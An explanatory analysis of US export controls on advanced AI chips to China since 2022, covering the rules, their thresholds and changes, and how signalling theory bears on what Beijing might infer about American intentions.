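# Semiconductor Export Controls as Signals of Intent in US-China AI Relations

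## The chip rules and the question they raise

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. These restrictions are export controls, rules that forbid selling or transferring an item abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. It has since extended them to memory chips, more countries and rented computing power, and relaxed them for some products.

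The controls mean that Chinese companies get fewer advanced chips or pay more for them. Chinese leaders also draw conclusions from the controls about what the United States wants, and those conclusions may affect whether the two governments can agree on anything about AI, from a hotline for accidents to limits on the most dangerous systems. Chinese leaders have little reason to sign an agreement if they expect the United States to use every agreement to hold China back, but they might still bargain if they see the controls as a limited military precaution or an opening position in negotiations.

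### Why chips matter and why Washington can withhold them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust by running enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the model. This process, called training, takes computing power, or compute, which comes from thousands of specialised chips linked together in data centres. Developers need more chips to run the finished model for users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute behind the leading models has doubled about every six months and grown 350 million-fold over 13 years.

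Governments that want some control over AI focus on compute because, as Ansari explains, they can detect it, measure it and deny it to others. A large training run needs buildings and a great deal of electricity, and engineers can count the operations that a chip performs. Governments can deny compute to others because few companies can make the hardware. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design many of the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips to other companies' designs, and the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Companies throughout this supply chain rely on American software, components and know-how. Data and algorithms have no such bottleneck because anyone who has them can copy them.

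Even so, the United States could not cut off China's supply of chipmaking tools alone, because a Chinese chipmaker turned away by an American toolmaker could go to a Japanese or Dutch one. Several allies adopted similar controls after a long diplomatic effort, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Exemptions helped persuade them. In December 2024, BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands from new controls on chipmaking tools in exchange for related controls of their own, according to *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a memorandum from the consultancy The Asia Group.

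According to CSIS, the October 2022 rules cut China off from high-end AI chips, from the tools and design software it would need to make its own chips, and from the Western components it would need to build its own tools. The tools are easier to withhold than the chips. They are heavy, sell in small numbers and need expert installation and upkeep, whereas factories make chips by the million and smugglers can hide them inside ordinary equipment. CSIS describes how Singapore charged three men in connection with $390 million worth of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, which they had allegedly bought under false pretences and moved to Malaysia. Ansari points out that the controls depend on someone being able to establish where a chip is and who is using it after the sale, but provide no means of doing so.

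### How a control works

BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a technical description. For AI chips the description is a performance threshold. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the rules, a chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score 4,800 or more on a measure of processing power:

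score = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

A chip reaches the processing threshold of 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second (600 × 8) or 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second (300 × 16). The rule covered only chips that also met the threshold for the speed of links between chips, so a manufacturer could keep the full processing power, slow the links and sell the chip to China without a licence.

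A year later BIS closed that route. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on links and kept the threshold of 4,800, now called total processing performance (TPP). It also covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density, roughly their processing power per square millimetre, reached 5.92. Without that addition, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from a larger number of small, efficient chips. Exporters could send chips somewhat below these levels to China if they notified BIS first and BIS did not object within 25 days. The rule largely excluded chips for consumer products such as gaming computers.

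Crossing the threshold triggers a licence requirement rather than a ban, and the outcome depends heavily on the standard officials use to review the application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can show good reason for an exception. Under a presumption of approval, they normally consent. Under case-by-case review, they start with no default. In 2022 BIS chose a presumption of denial for most applications concerning China. It used case-by-case review for chipmaking equipment bound for factories in China owned by companies from the United States and certain friendly countries, so the standard depended on the owner's nationality as well as the factory's location.

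A government can thus change what a rule means in practice without altering the threshold. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this by moving exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the original threshold, and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, that it will ship no more than half as much of the product to China as to customers in the United States, and that the buyer will screen its own users. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country.

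The rules also cover some goods made abroad. Most AI chips never pass through the United States on their way to a foreign buyer, so controls only on exports from the United States would miss them. BIS therefore relies on foreign direct product rules, which extend American licensing to goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology, software or equipment. The 2022 rule created two of these and widened a third, which applies to 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List. Foreign bodies on that list may not receive specified goods without a licence. The 2022 rule also required American citizens and companies to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, BIS added two more foreign direct product rules in December 2024.

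Since 2023, the rules have also required a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China to get a licence for controlled chips, wherever in the world it wants to install them. BIS said in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that it added this requirement because of purchases through foreign subsidiaries. Some doubt arose about the requirement in 2025, but BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

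Chinese companies could still rent computing capacity, for example by paying a data centre in Malaysia to run their training on chips they could not lawfully import. BIS had held since January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule of November 2026 narrows that position by regulating the chips that go into the data centre. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is 2,500 chips at the 2022 threshold of 4,800 TPP each, or about 570 at the H200 rule's ceiling of 21,000. The rule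 counts linked sites together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work across them.

### The rules since 2022

Published accounts of these rules often disagree by a few days, partly because BIS announces a rule, publishes it in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and brings it into force on different dates. BIS's press release for the 2023 chip rule gave the effective date as 16 November, while the Federal Register has 17 November. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* dates the next package to 2 December 2024, the day it was released, while ArentFox Schiff dates it to 5 December. BIS (2026) dated its announcement of the latest rule 15 November, but Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) places it on Monday 16 November, as President Donald Trump set out for China. The rule took effect on 19 November.

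| Date | Rule | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022; chip threshold in force 21 October | First controls | Required licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools going to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications |
| 17 October 2023; in force 17 November | First revision | Dropped the condition on link speed, added performance density, and covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries worldwide |
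| 2 December 2024 | Memory and tools | Added high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and 3 types of software |
| 15 January 2025; abandoned 13 May 2025 | Diffusion rule | Would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, in tiers of countries, and controlled some model weights |
| April to July 2025 | H20 ban and reversal | Required a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits; the government then agreed to allow sales |
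| 15 January 2026 | H200 rule | Moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China |
| 19 November 2026 | Overseas data centres | Required licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and for advanced chips going to five more countries |

AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. In the same December 2024 package, BIS added 140 names to the Entity List, including Chinese toolmakers, chip factories and investment companies.

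The diffusion rule targeted far more than China. It would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, initially those that took 10^26 operations or more to train, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS began to withdraw the rule two days before it was due to take effect, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. It did not remove most of the rule from the regulations until November 2026, when it issued a new rule. The November rule singles out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass chips on to China.

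In June 2026, export controls briefly extended to AI models themselves. The Commerce Department imposed them on two models from the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a security flaw, and two weeks later let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

### What Beijing might infer

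In the study of international relations, a signal is an action or statement from which another state infers the actor's aims, whether or not the actor meant it as a message. An official may tighten a threshold only to close a loophole, and readers in Beijing may still take the change as evidence of hostility.

Arms control means agreements between rivals to limit weapons or the military use of a technology. The United States and the Soviet Union practised it through much of the Cold War. For AI, it might mean a promise to keep machines out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, or a limit on the compute either side may use to train a model. Verification means checking, by agreed methods, that each party is keeping its word. A promise about nuclear launch would be very hard to verify, but a limit on compute might be easier because inspectors can count chips. Official dialogue means talks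 between the two governments. Scholars and retired officials from both countries also hold talks, known as Track II, but they cannot bind their governments.

People who study the controls interpret them in broadly three ways. On the narrow reading, the United States aims only to keep advanced chips from China's military and security services. The exemptions for consumer chips fit this reading, as does the November 2026 rule's exemption for systems that online retailers and social media companies use. The licence requirement applies to every buyer in China, civilian or military, but BIS argued in 2022 that China's policy of merging civilian and military research makes the two hard to tell apart.

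The broad reading is that the United States aims to hold back China's AI and its economy as a whole, an aim Beijing calls containment or suppression. Supporters of this view can point to the same country-wide requirement and to the controls on tools, which limit China's capacity to make advanced chips for any purpose. Some American observers describe the policy similarly. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies on complying with the rules, sees them as a long-term effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute for frontier models "for military and civilian purposes".

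On the transactional reading, Washington keeps, trades or sells the controls for revenue and bargaining advantage. The best evidence for this reading is the government's treatment of the H20 and H200 chips. It blocked the H20 and then released it within about three months.

The three explanations can all be true, since different officials may back the same rule for different reasons, but some provisions don't fit any of them well. Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese company's application for H200s can be judged on its merits if the chips are going to Shanghai, but faces a presumption of denial if they are going to a data centre in Malaysia. A government worried only about the Chinese military would be unlikely to prefer having the chips in China. A government intent on containment would refuse both applications, and one that wanted the money would approve both.

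Chinese officials therefore cannot tell what the United States intends from the text of the rules alone. They also have to consider what American leaders say, what they do when China complains or retaliates, and what they offer in talks. What should Beijing infer from the controls, what has it inferred, and has that made an agreement on AI more or less likely?

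## What signalling theory says about an export control

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence about a government's aims. The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes his "signals" as messages about intentions that a state can send easily, and his "indices" as features of its behaviour or makeup that would take too much effort to fake or are too integral to it. An ambassador's assurance of goodwill is a signal, while the size of a navy is an index because a government cannot easily pretend to have a fleet.

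An export control supplies both signals and indices. The explanation that BIS publishes with each rule is a signal, because officials choose the wording knowing that people in Beijing will read it. The rule itself, with its thresholds, its refused licences and the sales that American companies lose, is closer to an index. Later writers mostly call both "signals" and ask what a government gives up by sending one.

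### Costly signals and cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that a government could make without losing anything, whatever its aims. If a government trying to hold China back would call its controls limited just as readily as one worried only about the Chinese army, Beijing learns nothing from the description. A costly signal is one that a government with different aims would lose too much by sending. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) adds that the signal has to be costly only for a dishonest sender, so an honest one may lose nothing by sending it.

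Most work on the subject starts from two mechanisms that the political scientist James Fearon described in 1997. A government ties its hands by making a commitment more damaging to break later. A president who publicly promises to defend an ally will look weak after backing down, but a president who means the promise avoids that damage by keeping it. A government sinks costs by spending resources now that it cannot recover, whatever happens later. Fortifying a disputed island is informative because a government that did not intend to defend it would have little reason to spend the money.

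*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two mechanisms, instalment costs and reducible costs. Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, fall on the sender later whatever it does. The sender incurs reducible costs at the start but can partly recover them through its later conduct. Bomb shelters, for example, cost money at once but save lives if the government goes to war. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low.

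The chip controls are costly for the United States because American companies lose Chinese customers. Yoder distinguishes the intensity of a state's goals, meaning how badly it wants something, from their content, meaning how far its preferred outcome lies from the other side's. Washington's willingness to give up the sales is good evidence of intensity but poor evidence of content, because a government worried only about missile design might accept the same loss as one that wanted to hold back China's whole economy.

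### Whether denial is a signal

Officials may want a control for its direct effect. If it keeps advanced chips out of Chinese weapons laboratories, it has worked, even if nobody in Beijing draws any conclusion from it. Denial of this kind differs from a threat, which works only if the other side understands it. According to Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), every coercive threat contains a threatened punishment, a demand, and an assurance that the punishment will not follow if the target complies. "Stop or I'll shoot" has all three. "I'm going to kill you" has no demand, so the victim can only try to fight back or escape. Pauly's diplomatic example of a threat without a demand dates from the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when a senior American official replied "Take a number" when asked what Iran should learn from the war.

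A control meant only to deny China technology makes no demand, and in Jervis's narrow sense it is not a signal. Beijing can still learn about American aims from it, because some aims make such a control more likely than others do. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study of signals in AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that a signal can turn out to be costly by accident.

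Spindel (2025), in *Boom, Bling, Backbone, or Blip*, finds that many arms sales make little sense as attempts to shift the balance of power, and argues that they signal political alignment. The main case is arms sales to the Middle East before the 1967 Six-Day War. If governments read arms sales as evidence of friendship, they will probably read a refusal to sell chips as evidence that friendship is lacking. The chip controls are more conspicuous than an ordinary refusal because the 2022 rules cut off Chinese companies that had been buying advanced American chips for years.

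### A worked example

Bayes's rule is a formula for calculating how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. All the probabilities in this example are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose a Chinese analyst gives even odds to the narrow reading of American aims (a military precaution) and the broad reading (containment). Washington then bans advanced chips for the entire country. The analyst thinks that a government with broad aims would do so with probability 0.9 and a government with narrow aims with probability 0.4. The rule is:

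new odds on broad = old odds × (probability of the evidence if broad ÷ probability of the evidence if narrow)

The odds go from 1 to 1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or about 69%.

An American official then gives a speech calling the controls targeted. The analyst puts the probability of such a speech at 0.9 if the aims are narrow and 0.8 if they are broad, since a government with either aim would gain from giving it. The odds in favour of the broad reading fall to 2.25 × 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 2. The speech therefore lowers the analyst's belief in that reading only from about 69% to 67%, after the ban had raised it by 19 percentage points.

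The result depends heavily on where the analyst began:

| Belief in the broad reading at the start | After the ban | After the ban and the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 33% |
| 50% | 69% | 67% |
| 80% | 90% | 89% |

The ban and the speech together double the odds of the broad reading in every row. An analyst who started at 20% now puts it at about 33% and still thinks it unlikely, while one who started at 80% now puts it at about 89%. Neither has made a mistake. They saw the same events but disagree because they had different priors, the beliefs they held beforehand. In practice, those priors would come from earlier trade disputes, official histories and decades of dealings with the United States.

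Officials usually speak from the same agreed text, so a tenth speech adds almost nothing to the first. If the speeches were independent evidence, ten of them would lower the middle analyst's estimate from 69% to about 41%. Patell and Guest (2026) are somewhat more hopeful about repetition in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call private diplomatic assurances a standard case of cheap talk, but think that officials who emphasise the same goals consistently over time can still shift a rival's estimate, because such evidence, though noisy, has some value.

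A concession that a hostile government would rarely make changes the analyst's belief much faster. Suppose Washington took a step that the analyst expects with probability 0.5 if its aims are narrow and 0.1 if they are broad. The odds that its aims are broad would fall from 2 to 0.4, which lowers the probability from 67% to about 29%.

The most disputable number in the example is the 0.4, the chance that a government with narrow aims would ban chips for a whole country. An analyst who thinks such a government had no practical alternative might put it at 0.8, in which case the ban would raise belief in the broad reading only from 50% to about 53%. Much of the argument over what the controls reveal therefore depends on whether Washington could have kept chips from the Chinese military by narrower means.

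### Chips that serve civilians and soldiers

A security dilemma arises when the measures one state takes to protect itself make another less safe and provoke a response. Two states that both prefer peace can arm against each other because neither can be sure of the other's aims. The danger is greater for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. Scholars use the term "dual-use distinguishability" for how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart. When it is low, a hostile state can pass off military work as civilian, and a peaceful state has trouble proving that its work is civilian.

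*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the computing clusters that train leading AI models between missile silos and fermenters. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from above, and a cluster is also a big installation, with a heavy demand for electricity. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and a visitor may not be able to tell which. Similarly, the same machines in a cluster may serve commercial products, open research, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

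Kot (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that technology alone does not explain American suspicion of China. The United States worries far less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress. Kot traces the suspicion to two features of China's political economy: the merging of civilian and military work, which BIS cited in 2022, and the state's many formal and informal ways of directing private companies. Both make it harder for foreigners to judge where a chip will end up.

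According to Kot, these features explain how the controls came to cover the whole country. From the 1990s the United States approved exports for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. This meant judging buyers one by one, which is slow and expensive, and a company put on a restricted list can reappear under another name. As Xi Jinping's government drew the civilian and military sectors closer, American officials lost confidence that they could separate good buyers from bad, and eventually stopped trying to do so for the most advanced chips.

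If Kot is right, even a government with narrow aims would very probably have imposed a country-wide ban, so Beijing should not take the ban as strong evidence of broader aims. But the thesis rests on a single case, and Kot cautions that it clarifies how American policymakers see China without endorsing their view. Chinese officials may not share that view. An official in Beijing who believes that most buyers of AI chips are ordinary businesses, and that Washington could have listed the others, would find a country-wide ban much harder to explain by narrow aims.

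Beijing also has to work out whether an export control is a legitimate protective measure or a predatory one. Kot calls the ability to tell the two apart geoeconomic distinguishability. A rule that stops American technology from leaking to a foreign army also stops a foreign economy from acquiring something it needs, and the text of the rule is the same whichever purpose it serves. Washington restricts all the chips because it cannot tell which are for military use. Unable to tell whether the restriction is protective, Beijing prepares for the worst, and its preparations may then confirm American suspicions.

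### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Yoder compares two situations in which states try to influence each other's beliefs. In coercive bargaining, a state wants its rival to think that it cares intensely about an issue and will fight over it. In reassurance, a state wants its rival to believe that their goals are compatible, so that the rival will not take precautions against it. A state has reason to reassure only if the rival is uncertain of its goals, their goals are not too far apart, and the rival can protect itself in ways that hurt the state. China meets the last condition, since it can replace American chips with its own at the expense of American suppliers. It is less clear whether the other two still hold. Yoder thinks that relations between the two countries have already moved from reassurance towards bargaining, as each has become surer that their aims conflict.

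Yoder finds that states trying to reassure others face three barriers that bargainers mostly avoid. One is shifting power. A rising state has reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, so its good behaviour reveals little about its intentions. Yoder's main example is China in the early 2000s, which cooperated with institutions led by the United States. A China with hostile plans would also have cooperated, to avoid provoking opposition before it was strong, so American observers could not tell which kind of China they faced. On this view, the chip controls are part of an American hedge against a country whose assurances Washington could not verify.

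In AI the positions may be reversed. If the controls work as their supporters hope, the United States will pull further ahead, and any promise it made to leave China's civilian industry alone would have to hold once it was much stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They add a type shift problem, in which a government's aims can change with its personnel or as dominance comes within reach. Even a Chinese official who fully trusted the present administration would have to guess at the aims of the next one. But Yoder also observes that states worry less about the future intentions of a power in decline. Beijing's concern about American aims in 2035 should therefore depend partly on which country it expects to be ahead by then.

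Reassurance is also difficult because it usually requires a state to give up some protection, even if its aims are benign. A leader who makes an honest threat may lose nothing by it, because a leader who intends to carry out a threat never faces the penalty for backing down. Suppose Washington cares only about the Chinese military. The obvious way to prove it would be to sell advanced chips freely to Chinese hospitals, banks and online retailers, but some of those chips would probably reach the army. Washington imposed the controls to prevent exactly that, so it would hesitate to make the sales. It may then settle for gestures so small that a government with broad aims could copy them.

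Yoder also argues that economic cooperation reassures only if the deal favours the other side. Otherwise a hostile state would accept it too, for its own gain. The H200 sales that BIS may now approve are weak reassurance by this standard, because a government hostile to China might still approve them. They bring revenue to an American company, give American buyers priority and leave China without the best chips.

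Brundage, an AI policy researcher, points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same system can help or harm outsiders, and that disclosing the information needed to prove it harmless may compromise security, privacy or trade secrets. He still thinks the problem can be solved, because AI depends on physical inputs that inspectors can track and because rivals once managed to inspect each other's nuclear weapons sites.

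Public opinion does less to make a leader's assurances credible than it does for threats. Voters may punish a president who fails to carry out a threat, but a hawkish public has little reason to punish one who breaks a promise to a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which leaders faced a smaller political penalty for breaking an assurance than for abandoning a threat, or no penalty at all. But Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei in which audiences were willing to punish broken assurances enough to make assurances credible. The disagreement matters for chip controls because a president who promised Beijing to ease them and then tightened them might well gain support at home.

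The remaining barrier Yoder identifies is uncertainty about which issue motivates an act. China's push for control of the South China Sea could reflect an interest in natural resources, military position, control of shipping or national identity. The United States cares greatly about some of these and hardly at all about others. A state with threatening aims will claim whichever motive alarms its rival least, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

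American officials could have restricted chips out of concern about nuclear weapons design, mass surveillance, the race to build the most capable AI, or the market share of American companies. Beijing would find a military motive easier to accept than an economic one, so Washington would have reason to cite the military whatever its actual motive. Because an official who really had a military motive would say the same thing, the statement gives Beijing little information about which motive is real.

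Loosening a control creates the same uncertainty as imposing one. Suppose an analyst gives one-third probability each to the narrow, broad and transactional readings, and Washington then relaxes a rule. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that Washington would do this with probability 0.3 if its aims were narrow, 0.1 if broad and 0.8 if transactional. The analyst's belief in the broad reading, that Washington wants containment, falls from 33% to 8%. But belief in the narrow reading, that it has a limited military concern, also falls, from 33% to 25%, and belief in the transactional reading rises to 67%.

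An analyst who reaches that conclusion can at least take some American statements more seriously. States bargain best when they are frank about their priorities, since a state that claims to care equally about everything may win concessions on the wrong issue. Yoder draws on a formal model by Trager, in which even cheap talk reveals which of two issues a state values more. If Washington were willing to trade the controls, it would have reason to say truthfully what it wanted in return, even if nobody believed its claims of goodwill.

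Yoder allows that reassurance is still possible, for example if the worried state adopts limited containment and keeps it in place however the other side behaves. A hostile rival then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly intentions. A fixed, moderate set of chip controls might therefore help Washington learn about Chinese intentions, though it would not help Beijing learn about American ones.

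### What compliance would end the controls

When a state makes its threats more believable, it often makes its promises less believable, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. A target will give way only if it believes both that it will suffer for refusing and that it will be spared for complying. Gathering allies, passing sanctions into law and building up overwhelming force strengthen the first belief but tend to weaken the second. Pauly thinks this helps explain why American threats have succeeded only 18% to 31% of the time, depending on the estimate.

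Pauly finds three main reasons why a target may expect punishment whatever it does, and each has a plausible counterpart in the chip controls:

- **Entangled demands.** South Africa's leaders in the 1980s saw no point in giving up nuclear weapons to escape sanctions, because they expected the sanctions to continue over apartheid. China might similarly satisfy Washington about the military use of chips and find the same controls still in force because of surveillance or Taiwan.
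- **Spoilers.** The Reagan administration tried to separate the two South African issues until Congress passed comprehensive sanctions of its own. In the case of chips, Congress could write restrictions into law, and Japan and the Netherlands have controls on chipmaking tools that no American president can lift.
- **Self-incrimination.** A target may fear that by complying it will expose past misconduct and invite more punishment. A Chinese company that opened its data centres to inspectors might reveal smuggled chips, and BIS could respond with a new rule.

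The records of Saddam Hussein's government show a leader rejecting inspections once he saw no way out of sanctions. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes after the Gulf War but never fully accounted for them, and during the 1990s its leaders concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he preferred the latter.

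Strictly, the dilemma applies only where there is a demand, and the chip rules make none of the Chinese government. The H200 rule sets conditions that exporters and buyers have to meet. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memorandum from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes the rule as a move from strict exclusion to managed access. A Chinese company can gain access by satisfying BIS about a particular order, but no policy Beijing could adopt would oblige BIS to remove the licence requirement.

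What Beijing could do to end the controls depends on which reading of American aims is correct. If the aims are narrow, China would have to show convincingly that civilian chips stay in civilian hands. On Kot's analysis, that might mean loosening the state's hold over private companies, which would be a very large change to make for chips. If the aims are broad, China could satisfy Washington only by giving up its ambition to lead in AI. If they are transactional, China could end the controls by offering enough in return, but it would still have to judge whether Washington would keep the bargain. Survey experiments by Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro, which Pauly cites, suggest that a state with a reputation for reneging has trouble getting others to believe its assurances.

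Pauly's remedies follow from these causes. A coercing state can attach each demand to its own punishment, so that a partial concession brings partial relief. It can also keep potential spoilers out of the negotiation and share what it already knows with the target. The United States and Britain did much of this with Libya before the 2003 agreement in which Muammar Qaddafi gave up a nuclear weapons programme. Eight years later, American and British aircraft helped to overthrow him, a precedent that other governments are likely to remember.

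### The costly signals available in AI

CSET's study applies Quek's four mechanisms to AI and gives examples of each.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the commitment | National policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large investments in testing facilities |
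| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with some recovery depending on later conduct | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret, commitments to help develop investment standards, alternative design principles |

CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender is penalised if it fails to make good on them. This definition fits tying hands but not sunk costs, which the sender bears whether or not it keeps its word. The examples also vary in strength. A policy statement is a weak signal unless some audience will punish the government for reversing it, whereas a system that counted the chips in American data centres would cost money and expose secrets every year.

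Patell and Guest apply the same mechanisms to a much harder case, in which the United States has acquired AI powerful enough to dominate every rival. Sunk and instalment costs fail there because an aggressive government would incur them as willingly as a restrained one, having even more to gain from lulling its rivals until it is ready. Tying hands works little better, since a dominant state need not fear for its reputation. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets that the United States would place in escrow with a neutral holder and lose if it broke its promise. They admit that such schemes are far outside normal policy.

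Chip controls pose an easier problem. The stakes are lower, and the two governments will have to deal with each other again, so reputation still matters. Beijing is also uncertain about what advanced AI will make possible and who will get it first. Patell and Guest argue that such uncertainty reduces how much reassurance a rival needs. Washington would only have to make the worst interpretation unlikely enough that Beijing did not act on it, rather than prove that its own intentions were good.

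Private companies lead the development of AI, which complicates signalling between governments. CSET warns that companies' interests may diverge from their government's and that they may weigh the costs of a signal differently. When an American chipmaker lobbies to sell more to China, Beijing receives a second American signal from a sender with its own motives. CSET finds that several signals sent at once can strengthen or undercut one another.

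### If Beijing judges only capability

Some theorists would dismiss most of this analysis. They argue that no state can be sure of another's intentions, which can change overnight, so prudent governments prepare for what their rivals are able to do. Yoder describes a prominent school of thought that regards reassurance as effectively impossible for this reason. On this view, China would build its own chip industry whatever Washington's motive for the restrictions, because it has fewer chips and depends on a rival for the best ones.

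The objection is partly right. Present intentions are a weak guide to future conduct because power shifts and governments change. Even if China trusted the United States completely, it would have good commercial and military reasons to make its own chips. Evidence that China is seeking self-sufficiency therefore cannot show by itself that Chinese leaders adopted the broad reading.

Governments take account of intent. Kot's example is Washington's treatment of Taiwan, but it is imperfect because Taiwan is small and could hardly threaten the United States with its chips. The exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands are better evidence, since both countries have far more advanced chipmaking tools than China does.

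Jervis pointed out that states misperceive capabilities as well as intentions, and that excessive military optimism has often accompanied the outbreak of war. AI chips are especially hard to assess because US and Chinese officials can only estimate how many chips smugglers have moved or how much a given cluster would add to an army's strength. They have to rely partly on assumptions about what the other side is trying to do.

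The two theories lead to different expectations when Washington offers to sell chips it had previously withheld. A government that looked only at capability would ask whether the chips would make it stronger, while one that also judged intent would also ask why its rival had decided to sell. A refusal would not show which theory is right, because Beijing might turn the chips down simply to guarantee customers for its own manufacturers.

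## What Washington has said the controls are for

Nearly all the purposes BIS gave in the preamble to the October 2022 rule fit the narrow reading. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and decisions, to improve autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, and to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. BIS also objected to AI surveillance of Chinese citizens, a human rights concern rather than a military one.

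In the preamble, BIS acknowledged that chipmaking tools serve health care, transport and communications, but still held that China's ability to make advanced chips at home would be contrary to American interests. BIS was objecting to the capacity itself, whoever used it, which leans towards the broad reading, although it justified the objection by citing missiles and nuclear weapons.

The preamble is weak evidence of narrow aims because the law requires such reasons. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows controls only for genuine national security concerns or specific foreign policy objectives such as human rights.

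### Sullivan's lead and Sullivan's yard

Three weeks before the rule, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set out a more ambitious goal at a technology conference. According to the published text, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. Sullivan said this was no longer enough, and that the country had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as memory chips and advanced logic chips, which do the calculating.

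Under a sliding scale, each new generation of American chips allows an older one to be sold to China. A government that wants the largest possible lead has little reason to allow those sales while the older chips could still help China catch up. Seeking the largest possible lead fits the broad reading best, because civilian progress in China narrows the lead just as military progress does. Sullivan also drew a lesson from that year's sanctions on Russia, which in his account had forced its army to use chips from dishwashers. He said export controls could be more than a preventive tool and could "impose costs on adversaries".

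The American law firm Covington wrote in *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) that the new controls reflected an approach of "technology containment" that Sullivan had previewed in his speech.

Sullivan's language became more reassuring after the rule was published. On 12 October 2022, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the Biden-Harris Administration's National Security Strategy* (2022), he called the restrictions "carefully tailored" and said they rested on "straightforward national security concerns". He also adopted a slogan that think tanks had used for years, "small yard, high fence", which means strictly protecting a few critical technologies.

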